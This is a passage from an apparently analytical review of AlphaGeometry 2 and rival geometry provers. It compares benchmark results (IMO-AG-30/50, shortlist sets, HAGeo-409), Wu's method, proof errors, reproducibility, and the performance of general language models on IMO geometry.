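Chervonyi and colleagues also tested AG2 on IMOSL-AG-30, a set of 30 items made from 29 problems at the hard end of the IMO shortlists of 2002 to 2022. Experts had nominated these problems, but no contest used them. AG2 solved 20 of the 30 items, or 67%, compared with 95% of the IMO-AG-50 items that its language can express. Much of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of the problems, but we can't tell how much from the two figures alone.

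Unlike IMO-AG-50, the shortlist set leaves out problems that AG2's language cannot express. In *Seed-Prover*, Seed-Geometry's developers object that the set omits many hard problems, and they compare the two systems on 39 shortlist problems instead. Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AG2 solved 19. But AG2's team reported no results for ten of the 39, and Seed-Geometry solved at least three of those (2004 G8, 2011 G4 and 2011 G5). Seed-Geometry therefore solved at most 19 of the 29 problems with results for both systems, no more than AG2.

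If AG2's team left out the ten problems because the language could not express them, it covered 74% of the 39 problems, compared with 88% of IMO-AG-50. That would suggest that the language suits the IMO problems better than others of the same kind. AG2 would then have scored 49% on the 39 problems under IMO-AG-50's rule, which counts inexpressible problems as failures.

New contest problems avoid the tuning issue, but there are very few of them. AG2 solved 2024 P4 during that year's IMO, but the problem later became one of the 50, so it is already counted among the 42 that AG2 solved. IMO 2025 P2 is outside the set. AG2 solved it in 20 seconds, and Seed-Geometry solved it in 2 seconds, starting from a human translation.

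These two successes show that AG2 can solve unseen problems, but the problems were not especially hard, with difficulty ratings of 2.5 and 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. HAGeo, a program with no neural network, also solved each in under 20 seconds.

### How far simpler methods get

On the older 30 items, several methods without a language model come close to AG1 or beat it.

| Method | Solved out of 30 |
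|---|---|
| AG1's engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method | 15 |
| Wu's method and AG1's engine | 21 |
| AG1 | 25 |
| Random auxiliary points with HAGeo's engine | 25 |
| Wu's method and AG1 | 27 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

Wu's method, which Wu Wen-tsün published in the 1970s, gives every point coordinates, so the premises and the goal become polynomial equations. It then eliminates coordinates by repeated division. If the final remainder is zero, the goal follows from the premises for all but degenerate figures.

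The isosceles triangle from earlier gives a small example. Let B = (0, 0), C = (c, 0) and A = (x, y), and let D = (d, 0) be the midpoint of BC. The premise AB = AC becomes c(2x − c) = 0, and the midpoint condition becomes 2d − c = 0. To prove that AD is perpendicular to BC, one has to show that c(x − d) = 0. This follows from the identity

2c(x − d) = c(2x − c) − c(2d − c),

because both terms on the right are zero.

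Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems again by hand and solved 15 with the method, even though their software could not express four of the 30. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took less than five seconds each. Two of the 15, 2021 P3 and one half of 2008 P1, were among the five that AG1 had failed to solve, so AG1 and Wu's method together solved 27. The polynomials in Wu's method can become enormous, and when the method did not succeed quickly, the laptop usually ran out of memory within five minutes.

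HAGeo, presented in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, uses an engine like AG1's but chooses auxiliary points by hand-written rules. It searches the drawn figure for coincidences, such as three lines through one point or a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. It then adds a random selection of these points and reruns the engine, up to 4,096 times per problem. A version that adds random points without looking for coincidences still solves 25 problems.

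The random version's result shows that a system can score 25 on IMO-AG-30 without a learned method for choosing where to add points. It does not show that AG1's language model was useless, because the two systems differ in other ways too. HAGeo's engine is about 24 times faster than AG1's on these problems, and it can handle two names for the same point. On a larger set of 231 geometry problems, Sicca and colleagues report that AG1's language model added only about 6.5 percentage points over hand-written rules, compared with about 23 on the older set of 30.

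Nobody appears to have published results for Wu's method, random points or HAGeo on all 50 items. Chervonyi and colleagues leave the entries for Wu's method blank. HAGeo would need to solve about 14 of the 20 added items to match AG2's total, and AG2 itself solved 12 of them. That looks difficult because the 20 include the six that AG2's language cannot express.

Harder problems also separate the methods more clearly. HAGeo's developers built HAGeo-409, a benchmark of 409 olympiad-level problems rated for difficulty by users of an olympiad mathematics app. Its average difficulty rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. In the results in the table, HAGeo and the random version had 2,048 attempts per problem, and AG1 ran with a search of roughly comparable size.

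| Difficulty | Problems | AG1 | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Adding random points works well on the easier problems but almost never on those rated above 5. A good score on a set of mostly easy problems is therefore weak evidence of ability on hard ones. AG2 is missing from the comparison, so its advantage over HAGeo on hard problems is unknown.

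### The claim of "superhuman creativity"

Chervonyi and colleagues write that their geometry experts and IMO medallists see "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. Their first example is point E in the solution to 2024 P4, the foot of the perpendicular from A to line BI.

E is less unusual than it looks. BI bisects the angle at B, so reflecting A in BI gives a point A′ on line BC. E is the midpoint of AA′, so it lies on the line through K and L, the midpoints of AC and AB. HAGeo has a rule for finding points like this, where the foot of a perpendicular falls on another line. Its developers illustrate the rule with the same point, but with A and B swapped. HAGeo also solved 2024 P4, although its developers do not say which points it used.

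A shortlist problem, 2009 G7, is better evidence for the claim. A triangle ABC has incenter I, and X, Y and Z are the incenters of triangles BIC, CIA and AIB. The task is to prove that if XYZ is equilateral, ABC is too. Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of solutions that used heavy calculation or a proof by contradiction, and they expected AG2 to fail. AG2 solved it by adding 13 points, most of them centers of circles, and then chasing angles and ratios.

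Few people would find that proof, so "superhuman" is in one sense a fair description of the result. It is harder to say whether the proof took creativity, because AG2 can try thousands of sets of points on a problem and the experts judged the one that worked. The experts also worked with the team, and Chervonyi and colleagues describe no blind comparison with human solutions.

### Faulty proofs and hidden steps

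HAGeo's developers found a gap in AG1's published proof of 2020 P1. The ninth step assumes, without proof, that three points lie on one line. They therefore credit AG1 with 24 of the 30 items instead of 25. This is the only faulty AG1 proof they identify, and they suspect a programming mistake caused the error. They had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs by hand.

Sicca and colleagues found a more general problem when they rewrote AG1's engine. The engine used some rules that were in its code but not in its published list, and it did not name them in its proofs. It also checked some facts numerically in the figure, such as whether two triangles had the same orientation, without listing those checks. In the proof of 2009 P2, an auxiliary point D is one of the two intersections of two circles, and AG1 chose one at random. The proof works for that intersection, but a later step is false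 for the other, and the proof does not specify which to take.

Neither finding applies directly to AG2, because its team rewrote the engine. AG2's proofs list which facts of this kind they take from the figure, which addresses part of the criticism. But a proof that relies on such facts may cover only figures with the same arrangement. Chervonyi and colleagues also hard-coded the new engine's main rules for speed, though they say so openly.

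There appears to be no published error in an AG2 proof, but also no independent check of all 42 solutions. Joseph Myers gave full marks to one of them, the solution to 2024 P4.

Hand-made translations need checking too. Shen and colleagues asked three experts to judge 200 Lean translations of geometry problems. The experts accepted 157, and the team's program then found counterexamples to 22 of those. Many of the errors involved degenerate figures, and such errors matter less for AG2 because it starts from a properly drawn figure. Even so, expert approval is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it may seem.

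### What outsiders can reproduce

DeepMind released a Python version of AG2's engine and 27 translated IMO problems with figures and solutions. Anyone can use these to check that the engine proves a problem once it has the right auxiliary points. The release leaves out about a third of the 42 solved items.

Outsiders cannot repeat the search that found the points, because DeepMind has not published the language models or the code for training them and running the full search, which it says depends on internal infrastructure. The score of 42 therefore rests on the team's own report. AG2 is not unusual in this. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) write in *Euclid-Omni* that no IMO-level geometry system had released its training data or the program that generated it.

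### General language models since AG2

Chervonyi and colleagues also list scores of 0 on both IMO-AG-30 and IMO-AG-50 for two general language models, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini "thinking" model. They do not explain how they prompted the models, how many attempts they allowed or who graded the answers. With all-or-nothing marking, a model could make substantial progress on the problems and still score 0.

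The zeros are also out of date. The Google and OpenAI models at the 2025 IMO missed only the sixth problem, so both solved the geometry problem, P2. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn a perfect score, which includes full marks on geometry (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

Huawei's Celia system also scored 100%, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did. In an informal test described in the same article, Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42.

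Proofs in ordinary language still need careful marking. Shen and colleagues' MechGeo avoids this by having general models write proofs that Lean can check. It proved IMO 2026 P2 from its ordinary wording. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the Lean statement, and GPT-5.6-Sol planned the proof and divided it into smaller claims. MechGeo can turn such claims into polynomial equations and use a computer algebra program to find an identity like the one in the isosceles example. Lean then checks the result.

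Dividing the proof into smaller steps keeps the algebra manageable. For 2008 P1, a direct translation gives 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns. MechGeo replaced them with six systems of three equations in 10 unknowns, each with one extra condition, plus two smaller systems.

MechGeo's results depended on both its language model and its computer algebra program. On 231 Lean statements, most of them translated geometry problems, it proved 73 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 175 with GPT-5.6-Sol. Without the algebra program, the DeepSeek version proved only 29.

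AG2 still has some advantages over this approach. It needs no general reasoning model, and it solved the 2025 problem in seconds, whereas MechGeo's tests allowed two hours per problem. But a machine-checked proof of a new IMO geometry problem no longer requires a special geometry language.

### Newer tests

Several of AG2's developers have since worked on IMO-Bench, a group of tests written in ordinary language (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*). One test has 400 olympiad problems with short answers, 100 of them in geometry. Another has 60 problems that require full proofs, which human experts mark out of seven.

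The team renamed points, altered numbers or added irrelevant details in the short-answer problems to make memorized solutions less useful. Every model they tested did worse on the changed versions than on the originals. Familiar problems can therefore inflate a general model's score, which would be a serious concern if such models were scored on IMO-AG-50, whose problems are well known.

In August and September 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 71% of the geometry questions correctly, and the best model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, answered 88% correctly. Most of these questions require an angle or a length as the answer, so they test something different from the proofs in IMO-AG-50.

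For systems that use a formal language, HAGeo-409 offers more problems and a wider range of difficulty. Li and colleagues still tested their system on IMO-AG-30 in August 2026, although AG2 and TongGeometry had already solved all 30 problems. One reason may be that all 30 translations are public, while only some of AG2's are.
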